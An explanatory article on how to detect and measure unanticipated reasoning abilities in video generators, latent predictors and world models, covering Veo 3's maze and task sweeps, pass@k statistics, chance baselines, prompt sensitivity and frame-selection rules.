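# Detecting unanticipated reasoning abilities in models trained on non-text data

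## Models that learn from video, and why text-based tests can miss what they learn

Video models are neural networks that learn by predicting or generating video. Some can solve problems that their developers never trained them to solve, such as mazes. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 a picture of a maze with a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal. A text prompt asked for a video in which the red circle slides along the white path and stops on the green one. Google DeepMind had not trained Veo 3 for this task, but some of its eight-second clips showed a valid route, and a program confirmed that the circle crossed no walls. Veo 3 found a valid route in at least one of ten attempts for 78% of the 5×5 mazes. Its predecessor Veo 2, about half a year older, did so for 14%, and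 its failures were mostly due to the circle making an illegal move early in the clip.

The 78% is a pass@10 score, which counts a maze as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so a success rate of only 14% per attempt is enough to score 78%. (Veo 2's pass@10 score also happens to be 14%, which corresponds to about 1.5% per attempt.) The result is therefore good evidence that Veo 3 can produce valid routes, but much weaker evidence that it does so reliably.

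### Three types of video model

Models that learn from video produce different kinds of output, and the kind of output largely determines what an evaluator can measure. The table compares three types of video model to multimodal language models, which accept images or video but respond in text.

| Type of model | What it learns to predict | What it returns | What an evaluator can score |
|---|---|---|---|
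| Video generator | A clean clip, given a noisy version and a prompt | Frames | Whether events in the frames obey the rules of the task |
| Latent predictor | An internal encoding of hidden or future video | Lists of numbers | The size of the prediction error; what information the numbers carry |
| Action-conditioned world model | What follows a given action | Frames or encodings, step by step | How the prediction changes when the action changes |
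| Multimodal language model | The next piece of text | Text | Answers and stated explanations |

Most current video generators use diffusion or a close relative of it called flow matching. In diffusion training, the developer adds random noise to real clips and the network learns to estimate that noise. The usual training loss is the squared error of the estimate:

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise, ε̂ the network's estimate of it, xₜ the noisy clip, t the amount of noise and c the prompt. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. A network that has learned how objects move can estimate the noise better than one that has not, even though no term in the formula represents mazes, objects or gravity. This is one plausible source of abilities that nobody planned.

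The maze experiment tested a model that is now more than a year old, and the leading video generators have changed since then. Google has replaced Veo with Gemini Omni in its Gemini app. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a Google model that makes 15-second clips. According to a November 2026 comparison in the Chinese trade press, DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, this model reached the top of both rankings on Arena, a site where users vote on models' outputs. Its rivals include Kling 4.0 from the Chinese company Kuaishou and Seedance 2.5 from ByteDance, which can generate 30 seconds in one pass (ByteDance Seed, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026).

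A latent predictor does not draw anything. The best-known examples are Meta's V-JEPA models (the letters stand for "video joint-embedding predictive architecture"). During training, the developer hides parts of a clip, and the network predicts an encoding of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, gives the training loss, which in simplified notation is:

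‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(E′(y))‖₁

The encoder E turns the visible part of the clip, x, into numbers. The predictor P uses these numbers and markers Δ for the hidden positions to estimate the encoding of the target, y. A second encoder, E′, which is a slowly updated copy of E, produces the correct encoding. The operation sg ("stop-gradient") keeps the training signal from flowing into E′. Without these two precautions, the network could drive its error to zero by giving every clip the same encoding.

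According to the survey, working with encodings pushes the model towards higher-level content and away from pixel detail. A model that reproduces pixels must account for every leaf on a tree, whereas one that predicts encodings can ignore the leaves and still place the tree correctly. V-JEPA 2.1 is the most recent model in Meta's line that *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) lists. An evaluator can show such a model two clips and compare its prediction errors, or train a simple classifier on its internal numbers to see what information they hold. Error sizes cannot be compared directly across models because each model measures distance in its own encoding.

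An action-conditioned world model takes an action as an additional input. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write the general form as a probability distribution:

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Given the current state s and an action a, the model predicts the next state, the next observation o and a reward r. The state is the model's summary of the relevant past, which matters when part of the scene is out of view. Not everyone uses the term "world model" this way. Zidan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers often mean a learned transition function paired with a reward predictor, while others mean any general-purpose simulator. They also note that OpenAI's video generator Sora set off a debate about whether such systems qualify. Chang (2026), in *What are AI ‘world models’*, likewise found little consensus. For an evaluator, this dispute matters less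 than whether one can change the action and see what the model predicts instead.

An evaluator can test Google DeepMind's Genie models by interacting with the scenes they simulate. Genie 3 "simulates the future based on the agent's actions", according to a Google statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. Its successor, Genie 4, became available to some Google subscribers in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). A user sets the scene with text or an image and then moves through it, changing events with live prompts. An evaluator could place a ball behind a screen, run the simulation once with the screen lifted and once with the camera moving around it, and check whether the ball is in the same place both times. Such a test has to be short because, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the model supports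 about a minute of continuous interaction, and object permanence (the continued existence of things out of sight) can drift as a simulation runs on.

Some systems belong to more than one type. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a latent predictor that also takes actions. It predicts the encoded outcome of several candidate actions, and a planner uses these predictions to choose among them. On robot tasks with a lot of physical contact, its success rate was 89.7%, compared with 28.6% for earlier models of its family. In *VR-JEPA* (2026), a latent predictor guides a video generator through visual problems. Evaluators of these hybrids have to state which output a score refers to, because good frames, small prediction errors and successful actions are evidence of different things.

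The boundary between video models and language models has also become less clear. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* states that Gemini Omni Flash is a single model that returns both video and text, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes it as a combination of Gemini with the company's generative media models. When such a system solves a maze, the frames alone do not show which part of it found the route.

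### What counts as reasoning, and as unanticipated

Definitions of reasoning vary, but for testing it is enough to say that a model reasons when it combines several steps or constraints to reach a result that is not visible in the input. Solving a maze fits this definition because the picture does not show the route, and each stretch of the route has to connect to the last, avoid the walls and lead towards the goal. Edge detection, which Veo 3 can also do on request, does not fit because the edges are already in the picture.

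This definition also means that a test must require the model to combine constraints. A model can get through a maze with a single unbranched corridor by continuing along the open floor, so success there isn't evidence that it can combine constraints. Failures can also be misleading. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that solving a maze requires perceiving it, keeping track of walls and floor, and moving an object through it. A model that overlooks a thin wall may fail even if it can plan.

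Wiedemer and colleagues propose that video generators reason by *chain-of-frames*, working through a problem in successive frames much as a language model works through it in successive lines of text. In the maze, for example, each frame would move the red circle one small step along the route. The videos alone do not yet establish this, because many diffusion models refine all the frames of a clip together and so may not work out the route in the order the viewer sees it.

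An ability is *unanticipated* if the developer neither trained for it nor planned to test for it. Whether an ability qualifies therefore depends on the model, the developer and the time. Maze solving was unanticipated in Veo 3, but now that Wiedemer and colleagues have published the result, any developer can add mazes to its tests. VR-JEPA's developers set out to train it for visual problem solving, so success on those problems would not count as unanticipated.

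A task can appear in a model's training data without being a training target. Video generators learn from enormous collections of web video, which may well include clips of people solving mazes. Such clips would make it harder to tell whether a model had generalized or was reproducing something familiar. The term *zero-shot* means that the model received no training or fine-tuning for the task, as when Veo 3 is given only a maze and an instruction, but the model may still have seen something similar in its training data.

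### Why question-and-answer suites miss these abilities

Evaluators of language models rely heavily on sets of questions with known answers. A latent predictor cannot take such a test because it cannot answer in words. A video generator can show an answer, but only if someone has turned the question into a scene and has a method for scoring the resulting clip. One workaround is to connect the video model to a language model that produces the written answer, but the score then reflects both models, and the language model may have supplied the answer.

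Another workaround is to put the visual problem into text and give it to a language model, but this can change the problem. Wiedemer and colleagues gave their mazes to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, both as typed characters and as images. With typed characters, Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small grids and worse on 9×9 grids. With images, it generally struggled. Nano Banana, an image editing model, equaled or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes and failed completely on irregular ones. Wiedemer and colleagues take these results as a sign that it helps to solve a visual task step by step in a visual medium. A more cautious reading is that each model's score depends heavily on the format, and that a text version of a maze test cannot replace the visual one. The results are also weak evidence about current language models, because Google has since moved on to Gemini 4.

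Tests designed for video and robotics avoid the problem of testing in words, but they still cover only what their designers thought to include. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) cataloged 160 benchmarks for robots, embodied agents and world models and sorted them into twelve capability areas. Long-horizon planning had 26 benchmarks and the quality of generated video had 19. Almost none measured counterfactual ability (predicting what would have happened after a different action), even though responding to different actions distinguishes an action-conditioned world model.

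Even where a benchmark exists, the way it is scored can hide an ability. Jena and colleagues found that 43 of the 160 benchmarks score a prediction or a generated video, typically for realism or physical plausibility, without carrying out any action. Only four turn a prediction into action and score the outcome. In a maze test, a clip of a circle gliding smoothly through a wall could score well on visual quality, while a blurry clip showing a perfect route could score badly. An evaluator who saw only those scores would have no reason to suspect that a model could solve mazes.

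### Scores, abilities and two kinds of error

*Performance* is what a model does on a given test, and *competence* is what it can do under suitable conditions. A model might fail a maze drawn as a black-and-white grid but solve the same maze drawn as an apartment floor plan. Its performance on the grid would then understate its competence. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, since a better picture or prompt might always raise the scores.

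That conclusion holds only if the model didn't rely on a *shortcut cue*, a feature that goes with the right answer in the test but is not what the test is meant to measure. For example, if the correct route in every test maze were the widest corridor, a model could score well by following the width, and its score would overstate its ability to plan a route. Similarly, Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to the people watching him. A high score therefore sets a lower bound on an ability only after someone has ruled out the cues that could have produced it.

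*Over-attribution* means crediting a system with an ability it lacks. For example, saying that Veo 3's video network can solve Sudoku would be over-attribution if, as Wiedemer and colleagues suspect, the language model that rewrites users' prompts worked out the solution. *Under-attribution* means missing an ability that a system has. For example, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that a latent predictor cannot track hidden objects because it cannot answer questions about them.

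Both errors can lead to bad decisions. Google DeepMind presents Genie 4 as a possible place to train software agents and is exploring its use in robotics. A robotics team that wrongly credited the model with stable object permanence could train a robot in scenes where objects change while out of view, and the robot might then expect the same in a real warehouse. Under-attribution is more likely to go unnoticed. Google DeepMind describes pre-launch safety evaluations of Genie 4 that aimed to prevent harmful or malicious content. Such tests make sense for a product that makes video, but they would not reveal an unexpected ability to plan movement through an unfamiliar building. That ability matters little in a film-making tool, but the same network could also end up in software that steers a drone, where it would matter a great deal.

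There tends to be a tradeoff between missing a real ability and crediting a model with one it lacks. If Wiedemer and colleagues had required a valid route on every attempt, they might have dismissed an ability that Veo 3 has. Accepting one success in ten made the ability easier to find, but also made them more likely to mistake success from luck or shortcut cues for it.

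## Searching for abilities nobody trained for

In a broad first search, or *sweep*, an evaluator tries many tasks on a model, with only a few attempts at each. The evaluator usually sets a lenient pass mark, because a task the model fails at this stage will probably not be tested again. Wiedemer and colleagues ran such a sweep on Veo 3, and later studies of video reasoning have built on it.

### The Veo 3 sweep

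For each of the 62 tasks in the sweep, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, generated twelve videos, and judged for themselves how many solved the task. They take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate close to one as a sign that it solves the task reliably. The sweep accounts for only 744 of the study's 18,384 videos. The rest were used in larger tests of seven tasks, including mazes.

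They sorted the tasks into four levels, and in their view each level builds on the ones before. In *perception* tasks, the model has to pick out or clean up what is in an image. In *modeling* tasks, it has to show events that make physical or logical sense, such as a rock sinking. In *manipulation* tasks, it has to change a scene in a specified way, and in *reasoning* tasks, it has to reach a goal through several steps.

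| Level | Tasks | Examples (successes out of 12) | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 11 | Removing noise (12), detecting edges (11), separating objects (4) | 92% |
| Modeling | 18 | Reflections in a metal sphere (12), a floating bottle cap (7), flammability (3) | 63% |
| Manipulation | 18 | Opening a jar (12), removing a background (10), colorizing a photo (1) | 75% |
| Reasoning | 15 | Driving a robot to a target (7), connecting matching colors (3), sorting numbers (1) | 33% |

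The medians are based on Wiedemer and colleagues' success rates for each task. They leave out one perception task, interpreting Rorschach ink blots, which has no correct answer. Reasoning tasks had the lowest scores, as the order of the levels suggests, but manipulation tasks scored higher than modeling tasks, even though manipulation supposedly depends on modeling. The levels are therefore more useful as a checklist when searching for abilities than as a theory of how abilities develop.

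Scores also depended on what the scorers counted as a success. When the task was to get a walnut out of an aquarium, Veo 3 retrieved it with a tool in eleven of twelve clips, but in only one clip did it do so without anything passing through the glass. (The table uses the higher score.)

All of the 62 tasks except the ink blots have a success rate above zero. Wiedemer and colleagues show failures separately, including tying a knot, folding laundry, finding a word in a grid of letters and completing a jigsaw puzzle. The 62 tasks therefore look like a list of what worked, and it is unclear how many tasks the researchers tried in total. An evaluator needs to record that total, because they should expect more accidental successes when they try more tasks.

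### How many successes could be accidents

Suppose that 2% of clips look correct by accident, for instance because an object happens to drift to the right place or because the scorer is generous. The chance of at least one such clip in twelve attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹² ≈ 21.5%

A model with none of the 62 abilities would then appear to have about 13 of them (62 × 0.215).

The 2% is only an assumption, and the true figure varies from task to task. Five numbered bubbles popping in random order will pop in ascending order in only one clip out of 120. Random guesses succeed much more often in a separate counting test by Wiedemer and colleagues, in which Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture. Each picture showed between one and nine animals, so a random guess would be right once in nine attempts, and at least once in ten attempts 69% of the time. Veo 3 reached 93% with ten attempts,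 which is a good result but should be compared with 69% rather than zero. Veo 2 scored around chance.

The actual sweep looks better than the worst case of 13 accidents. Only five tasks had just one success: colorizing a photo, rotating two metal balls in one hand, letting water flow through a network of channels, popping numbered bubbles in order, and applying a rule inferred from example grids. Three of these five are reasoning tasks, so the evidence is weakest for some of the most interesting claims.

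Twelve attempts also give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. The 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate, a standard method for small samples, runs from about 1.5% to 35% for one success in twelve, from 0% to about 24% for no successes, and from about 76% to 100% for twelve successes. A model may therefore be better at a task it never solved than at one it solved once.

With a 2% accident rate, requiring two successes instead of one would cut the expected number of false abilities from 13 to about 1.4. But it would also miss more real ones. If a model can do something 10% of the time, the chance of detecting that ability would fall from 72% to 34%. It is usually better to require only one success, then test each apparent ability again.

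The second test needs fresh items, because twelve clips made from the same image only show whether the model can handle that image. Suppose the evaluator makes 50 new items for each candidate, generates one clip per item and requires at least four successes. If 2% of clips succeed by accident, a false candidate would pass less than 2% of the time, so about 0.25 of the original 13 would pass on average. An ability with a true success rate of 15% would pass about 95% of the time.

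The evaluator should also fix the prompt and the scoring rule before the retest. Someone who tries five prompts with twelve clips each has made 60 attempts, and the chance of at least one accident rises to 70%. Even a careful retest does not protect against shortcut cues, because the new items may contain the same cue.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in a second search on Veo 3, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* They had five experts pick cases in twelve categories, mostly from existing benchmarks, and generated six clips for each case. Veo 3 could trace a path in simple settings with few branches, but it nearly always failed when the route was long and had many branches. They conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. This is compatible with the first sweep because that sweep did not require reliability.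 Six clips are also too few to rule out an ability, because zero successes in six is compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%.

### Where the tasks come from

A sweep can only find abilities that its tasks require, so the choice of tasks matters as much as the number of attempts. Many of the perception tasks in the Veo 3 sweep are classic computer vision problems, such as detecting edges and separating objects. These come with images, correct answers and scores for specialized systems. But vision researchers already care about these tasks, and demonstrations of them are probably common in web video. A sweep limited to them would provide little evidence about planning or memory.

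An evaluator can search more widely by starting from a taxonomy of human cognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework with ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning and inhibition, problem solving, and social cognition. The evaluator can go through the list and ask what each faculty would look like in video. To test attention, for example, they could ask a video generator to keep a single ball glowing while several identical balls move around it. Metacognition is harder to turn into a scene, and a model's failure there might only mean that nobody has found a good way to test for it.

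Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so these are sensible places to look for abilities that others have missed. They also expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that humans lack, which a search based only on human faculties would miss. For example, few people would think to test deblurring after reading a list of human abilities, but Veo 3 removed the blur from a photograph in all twelve clips.

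Tests for infants and animals have a different advantage, which is that the subject doesn't have to explain anything. Most of them use simple scenes with objects that move, disappear or collide, which suits video models. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) takes many of its tasks from this tradition. It draws on the theory of core knowledge, according to which humans have a few basic systems early in life for representing things like objects and number. Its tasks cover object permanence, solidity and causality, along with mental rotation, navigation and abstract patterns.

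The suite can also produce fresh items. Contributors proposed more than 500 task designs, and reviewers approved 150. For each approved design, a programmer wrote a generator that produces as many versions as needed, each with a starting image, an instruction and a correct video. Fixed rules score the model's answer, and the resulting rankings agree closely with human preferences. The scenes are kept plain so that texture and camera movement don't affect the score. However, a model trained mostly on realistic footage may do worse on plain shapes than on a realistic version of the same problem.

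All of these approaches rely on people to think of the tasks. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used a language model instead. This model, the "scientist", looks at a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a computer program, with instructions and a scoring method. It discards the task if it is too similar to existing ones. Otherwise a second model, the "subject", attempts it several times, and the task and result go into an archive that the scientist draws on in the next round.

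With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks to be clear and valid. About a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end of the run, so the search had not run out of things to test. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human judgments, but they agreed less on very difficult tasks and were somewhat too high overall. Scores that are too high are a problem when searching for surprising successes, because every undeserved pass adds a false ability to the list.

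Lu and colleagues tested only language models, and no equivalent system yet seems to exist for finding unknown abilities in video generators. Such a system would need to make a starting image for each task and check the resulting clip without relying on a lenient judge. It would also be more expensive, since giving 1,330 tasks twelve clips each would take 15,960 videos, almost as many as the entire Veo 3 study. A language model might also favor tasks that are easy to put into words, which are not necessarily the ones at which a video model would be surprisingly good. The generators in *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* produce items automatically, but people still have to invent the tasks.

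### Abilities found in other models

Researchers have reported several other abilities that a video model's developers had not trained for. They use terms such as "few-shot" and "zero-shot" differently, so it helps to check what each model received before the test.

In *From Generation to Generalization*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly video diffusion models pick up new tasks. They turned each example into a short video that starts with the problem and ends with the solution, then trained a small set of additional weights on these videos, typically using three to 30 examples. The original network stayed unchanged. The last frame of the model's video for a new problem served as its answer. Trained this way, the video generator CogVideoX1.5 solved 16.75% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of colored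 grids. GPT-4o solved 9% and OpenAI's o1-preview 21%, though both are now long out of date.

In language models, "few-shot" often means that the examples are in the prompt and the weights stay the same. Here the weights change, so the result is not zero-shot. Acuaviva and colleagues argue that a model can only learn from so few examples if it already has most of the relevant knowledge. That is plausible, but the examples clearly teach the model something too. In a task that involved marking the dogs in photographs, overlap with the correct area rose from about 22% with three examples to 59% with 30. Comparing models trained on different data helps to separate the two explanations. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025), Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues found that video diffusion models needed less data than language models to learn visual games, route planning and ARC-AGI puzzles, which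 suggests that training on video had given them a head start.

Another example is a model that predicts what a robot will see as it moves. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained one network from scratch on text, images, video and recordings of robot navigation. In the navigation data, each action was a string of numbers for distance and rotation. The trained model also responded to commands in ordinary language. Given four frames and "get out of the shadow!", it generated a plausible view of the journey out of the shadow. Tong and colleagues call this a zero-shot ability.

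It remains only a candidate because the evidence consists of selected examples without a success rate, and because the training data included videos with actions described in words, which gave the model some practice in linking language to movement. The researchers' measurements of navigation are stronger evidence that general training helps. With the total amount of training held constant, performance was competitive when only 1% of the data came from robot navigation, and more navigation data barely improved it.

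The evidence for an untrained ability is weakest in medical imaging. In *Are Video Models Emerging as Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners in Medical Imaging?*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used a model trained on everyday images and video to predict how organs move as a patient breathes. It outperformed four specialized methods. For lungs in a public dataset, its predictions had an overlap score of 95%, compared with 89% for the best alternative. Lai and colleagues say the model had never seen medical data, but they had fine-tuned the component that converts images into tokens on their own CT scans. The standard input also included organ outlines from a separate medical system, and removing them lowered the score for lungs from 95% to 89% in a test on a mixed dataset. The result may still be useful to doctors, but it is not clear evidence of an ability that appeared without medical training.

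### Checking whether an ability was really untrained

When the training set is secret, an evaluator cannot look up whether a model has practiced a task, but the developer may describe the training objective. Wiedemer and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, state that removing noise is the only one of their perception tasks that video models are explicitly trained to do. The training videos may still contain demonstrations of the other tasks, so it helps to ask separately about the objective, the contents of the data, and any later fine-tuning. The question about fine-tuning should cover every component, as the medical example shows.

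An evaluator can rule out memorized answers by generating mazes after the model's release and keeping them private, as Burnell and colleagues recommend for cognitive tests in general. But a model that has seen many solved mazes may have learned a general method that also works on new ones. The evaluator could therefore invent a rule that is unlikely to appear in any video, such as allowing the circle to cross blue walls only after it touches a yellow square. Success would then be hard to attribute to a demonstration the model had seen in training, provided the clip could not pass by accident.

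Differences in performance between prompts can also suggest that a model is drawing on familiar footage. Veo 3 separated objects more accurately when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, and Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that this is because green screens are common in video. If performance stays the same when the colors, objects and style change, this is some evidence that the model doesn't depend on particular clips.

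Researchers who train a model themselves can give a firmer answer. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* describes further training of Wan2.2, an open video generator, on 100 of the suite's tasks, with the other 50 withheld. With more training data, performance improved on the withheld tasks as well, but it leveled off well below human performance. The experiment shows that practice on some tasks improved performance on others, which a test of a finished commercial model cannot establish. However, Wan2.2 may have seen similar problems during its original training, so the experiment does not show that these abilities arose without relevant training.

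For most commercial video generators, an evaluator can justifiably claim at most that the model has no known training for the task. Claiming more requires access to the training data or help from someone who has it.

### Why gradual improvement can look sudden

An ability may seem to appear suddenly when a new model is released. Researchers have debated a similar pattern in language models for several years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller models do not, and says that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it. An ability can be unanticipated without being emergent in this sense, because it can improve slowly and predictably while nobody is measuring it.

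*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that abilities appear to emerge suddenly because of the choice of metric. An all-or-nothing metric gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers found that larger models got an increasing share of the digits right in addition problems. Someone who counted only completely correct sums would see no improvement at first and then a rapid rise.

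The same can happen in a maze with a 20-step route, where a single wrong step ruins the clip. The table assumes that the model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others, and shows what happens as that probability rises by five percentage points at a time.

| Success per step | Success on the whole route | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.5% | 14% |
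| 86% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 91% | 15% | 81% |
| 96% | 44% | 99.7% |

Veo 2 scored 14% on 5×5 mazes and Veo 3 scored 78%, close to the scores in the first and third rows. Under these assumptions, making each step about ten percentage points more reliable would be enough to explain the difference. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and two models are too few to distinguish a jump from a steady climb. But the example shows why a large change in a pass rate is weak evidence of a new kind of ability.

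The choice of metric does not fully explain sudden improvements, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two multiple-choice exams, continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, also began to improve markedly once the model's training loss had fallen below a certain point. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it is sudden on one metric and gradual on another. The suddenness was still contested in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

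An evaluator of video models can avoid much of this dispute by recording a graded score alongside the pass rate. In a maze, the score could be how far the circle gets before its first illegal move. If that distance grows from one model to the next, later models may solve the whole maze, even if the pass rate is still near zero. Partial credit can be misleading, though. In one task from *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite*, a dot has to fetch a key and take it to the matching door, and 30% of the score is for moving through the maze. A model could earn those points by wandering around, so a rising graded score is a reason to retest the ability rather than a sign that the model already has it.

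## Getting a non-verbal model to show what it can do

A failed test shows only that a model did not succeed under that test's conditions. Research on dogs and hidden objects shows how misleading those conditions can be. In the *invisible displacement* task, an experimenter puts a reward in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog that the container is empty. A dog that has kept track of the reward should search behind the screen. *Object permanence in domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) and gray wolves* (Fiset and Plourde, 2013) found that dogs and wolves could locate an object after watching it disappear, but failed when it moved out of sight inside a container.

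Early researchers took such failures to mean that dogs lack object permanence. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) argues that the task was flawed because the moving container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. The paper cites an experiment by Müller and colleagues in which a container made dogs worse even at tasks where the displacement was visible. Those tasks did not require dogs to work out an unseen movement, so an inability to do so cannot explain the errors.

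Other measures avoid the container. In *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* (2023), Völter, Tomašić and colleagues showed 14 pet dogs an animation of a ball rolling behind a narrow pole. In one version the ball came out on the other side, and in another it vanished. The dogs looked longer when the ball vanished, and their pupils grew larger. With real objects, they also explored the object more after it had disappeared when it should not have.

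Zentall and Pattison's review *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (2016) concludes that dogs can also understand invisible displacement, but Völter and colleagues call this controversial. The evidence that dogs expect hidden objects to persist is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can follow every unseen movement.

A video generator can also fail for reasons unrelated to its reasoning ability. Veo 3 tends to keep everything moving, so it may solve a puzzle and then spoil the solution by animating it. Before reporting that a model cannot solve mazes, an evaluator should check that it can move a circle along a single corridor without changing the walls. If it can't, its failure on a branching maze is only weak evidence that it can't plan.

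### Wording

Wiedemer and colleagues measured how prompt wording affected Veo 3's performance on a symmetry task. The starting image was a grid with a colored pattern on its left half, and the model had to mirror the pattern on the right half. A clip passed only if every cell was correct. They tried ten prompts on 25 familiar shapes, such as letters and a wineglass, and on 25 random patterns. The table shows seven of the ten prompts.

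| Prompt, in shortened form | Familiar shapes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly reflect the pattern and leave the existing half unchanged | 48% | 68% |
| The same, with a static camera | 42% | 65% |
| Fill in the cells one by one to make a symmetrical pattern | 32% | 12% |
| Reflect the pattern | 28% | 40% |
| "You're a master symmetry solver", then the task | 24% | 8% |
| Complete the pattern by filling the grid on the right | 12% | 4% |
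| A pixel artist draws a symmetrical pattern | 8% | 20% |

The gap between the best and worst prompt was 40 percentage points for the shapes and 64 for the random patterns. Ambiguous wording explains some of this gap. The prompt that did worst on random patterns never mentions symmetry, so a model could follow it reasonably and still fail. But the "master symmetry solver" prompt describes the task clearly and scored only 8% on the same patterns.

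The wording of a prompt can even reverse which kind of input a model handles better. With the best prompt, Veo 3 did better on random patterns than on familiar shapes. With the one-cell-at-a-time prompt, it did much better on familiar shapes. An evaluator who used only the second prompt might have concluded that the model relies on having seen the shapes before, but the results with the best prompt give no reason to think so.

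Wiedemer and colleagues also found several ways to work around Veo 3's tendency to keep things moving. Users can specify in the prompt what must not change, or request a static camera. They can also include something that can move harmlessly, such as a spinning color wheel in the corner, which helps the rest of the picture stay still. Requesting slow, step-by-step movement helps with mazes, and requesting an instant change often helps with image edits.

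### The picture, and the frame that counts

The appearance of a scene can matter as much as the instructions. In a segmentation test, Veo 3 had to cover each object in a photograph with a flat color. The score was the overlap between the model's region and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over the objects. With the same starting photographs, Veo 3 scored 0.74 when the prompt asked for a green background and 0.66 when it asked for white.

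The familiarity of green screens is one possible explanation, but the scoring may also have contributed. The scoring program sorted pixels by hue. Pure white has no hue, so the program may have had more trouble separating objects from a white background. An evaluator could check this by scoring some clips by hand.

The starting image is also worth varying. Wiedemer and colleagues advise making abstract tasks look realistic because Veo learned from realistic videos. An evaluator could measure the effect by drawing the same 50 mazes in several styles. Wiedemer and colleagues tried a second format for one of the failures they report. Veo 3 could not move balls in the directions shown by arrows, and it still failed when they let it remove the arrows before the motion began.

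Evaluators of a video model have to choose which frame to score as its answer. An eight-second Veo clip has 192 frames. Scoring the last one is simple, but it penalizes a model that reaches the solution and then keeps going. Scoring the best frame avoids this but can reward accidents. For example, if a model is asked to show a certain number of animals and adds them one at a time until there are nine, some frame will match any correct answer from one to nine. Wiedemer and colleagues avoided this problem in their counting test by scoring the last frame.

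A better rule is to choose the frame to score without looking at the answer. The prompt can ask for a glowing red dot once the goal is reached, and the evaluator can score the frame in which the dot appears. *WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video world models, uses a different rule for a task in which the camera moves away and comes back. It estimates the camera's position in each frame of the return journey and compares the frame closest to the starting position with the original image. This does not penalize a model for returning early or favor frames that happen to look right.

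### How many attempts to allow

Veo 3's pass@10 score of 78% on 5×5 mazes is consistent with different average success rates per attempt. The rate would be 14% if every maze were equally hard, 78% if Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes every time and the others never, and 7.8% if it solved each of those mazes exactly once in ten attempts. Publishing pass@1 alongside pass@10 would help distinguish these cases.

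Extra attempts also help a model that is guessing, as in the animal-counting test. The table compares a model that succeeds on 14% of attempts with one that guesses correctly on 10%, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Attempts per problem (k) | 14% success per attempt | 10% success by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 53% | 41% |
| 10 | 78% | 65% |
| 20 | 95% | 88% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

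The chance baseline should use the same k as the model's score. If a single guess is right 10% of the time, ten guesses will include a right answer about 65% of the time, so a pass@10 of 78% beats chance by 13 percentage points, not 68. With 50 attempts, the model's score and the baseline are almost impossible to tell apart.

Mazes have no obvious guessing rate, but an evaluator can measure one. They could ask the model for ten clips of a circle sliding along the white path, without mentioning the green goal, and count how many show the circle reaching the goal legally.

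Taking the most common answer instead of the best one can reveal errors that pass@k hides. In a test of visual analogies, Veo 3 had to apply the change shown in one object to another. Wiedemer and colleagues matched each result to one of three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%. On reflections and rotations, Veo 3 scored below that, and its majority-vote score fell as the number of attempts rose. It usually reflected or rotated the object, but about the wrong axis. Pass@10 would have hidden these errors, since a model that is right 25% of the time would score 94%. Naming the axis in the prompt might help, but it would also give away part of the answer.

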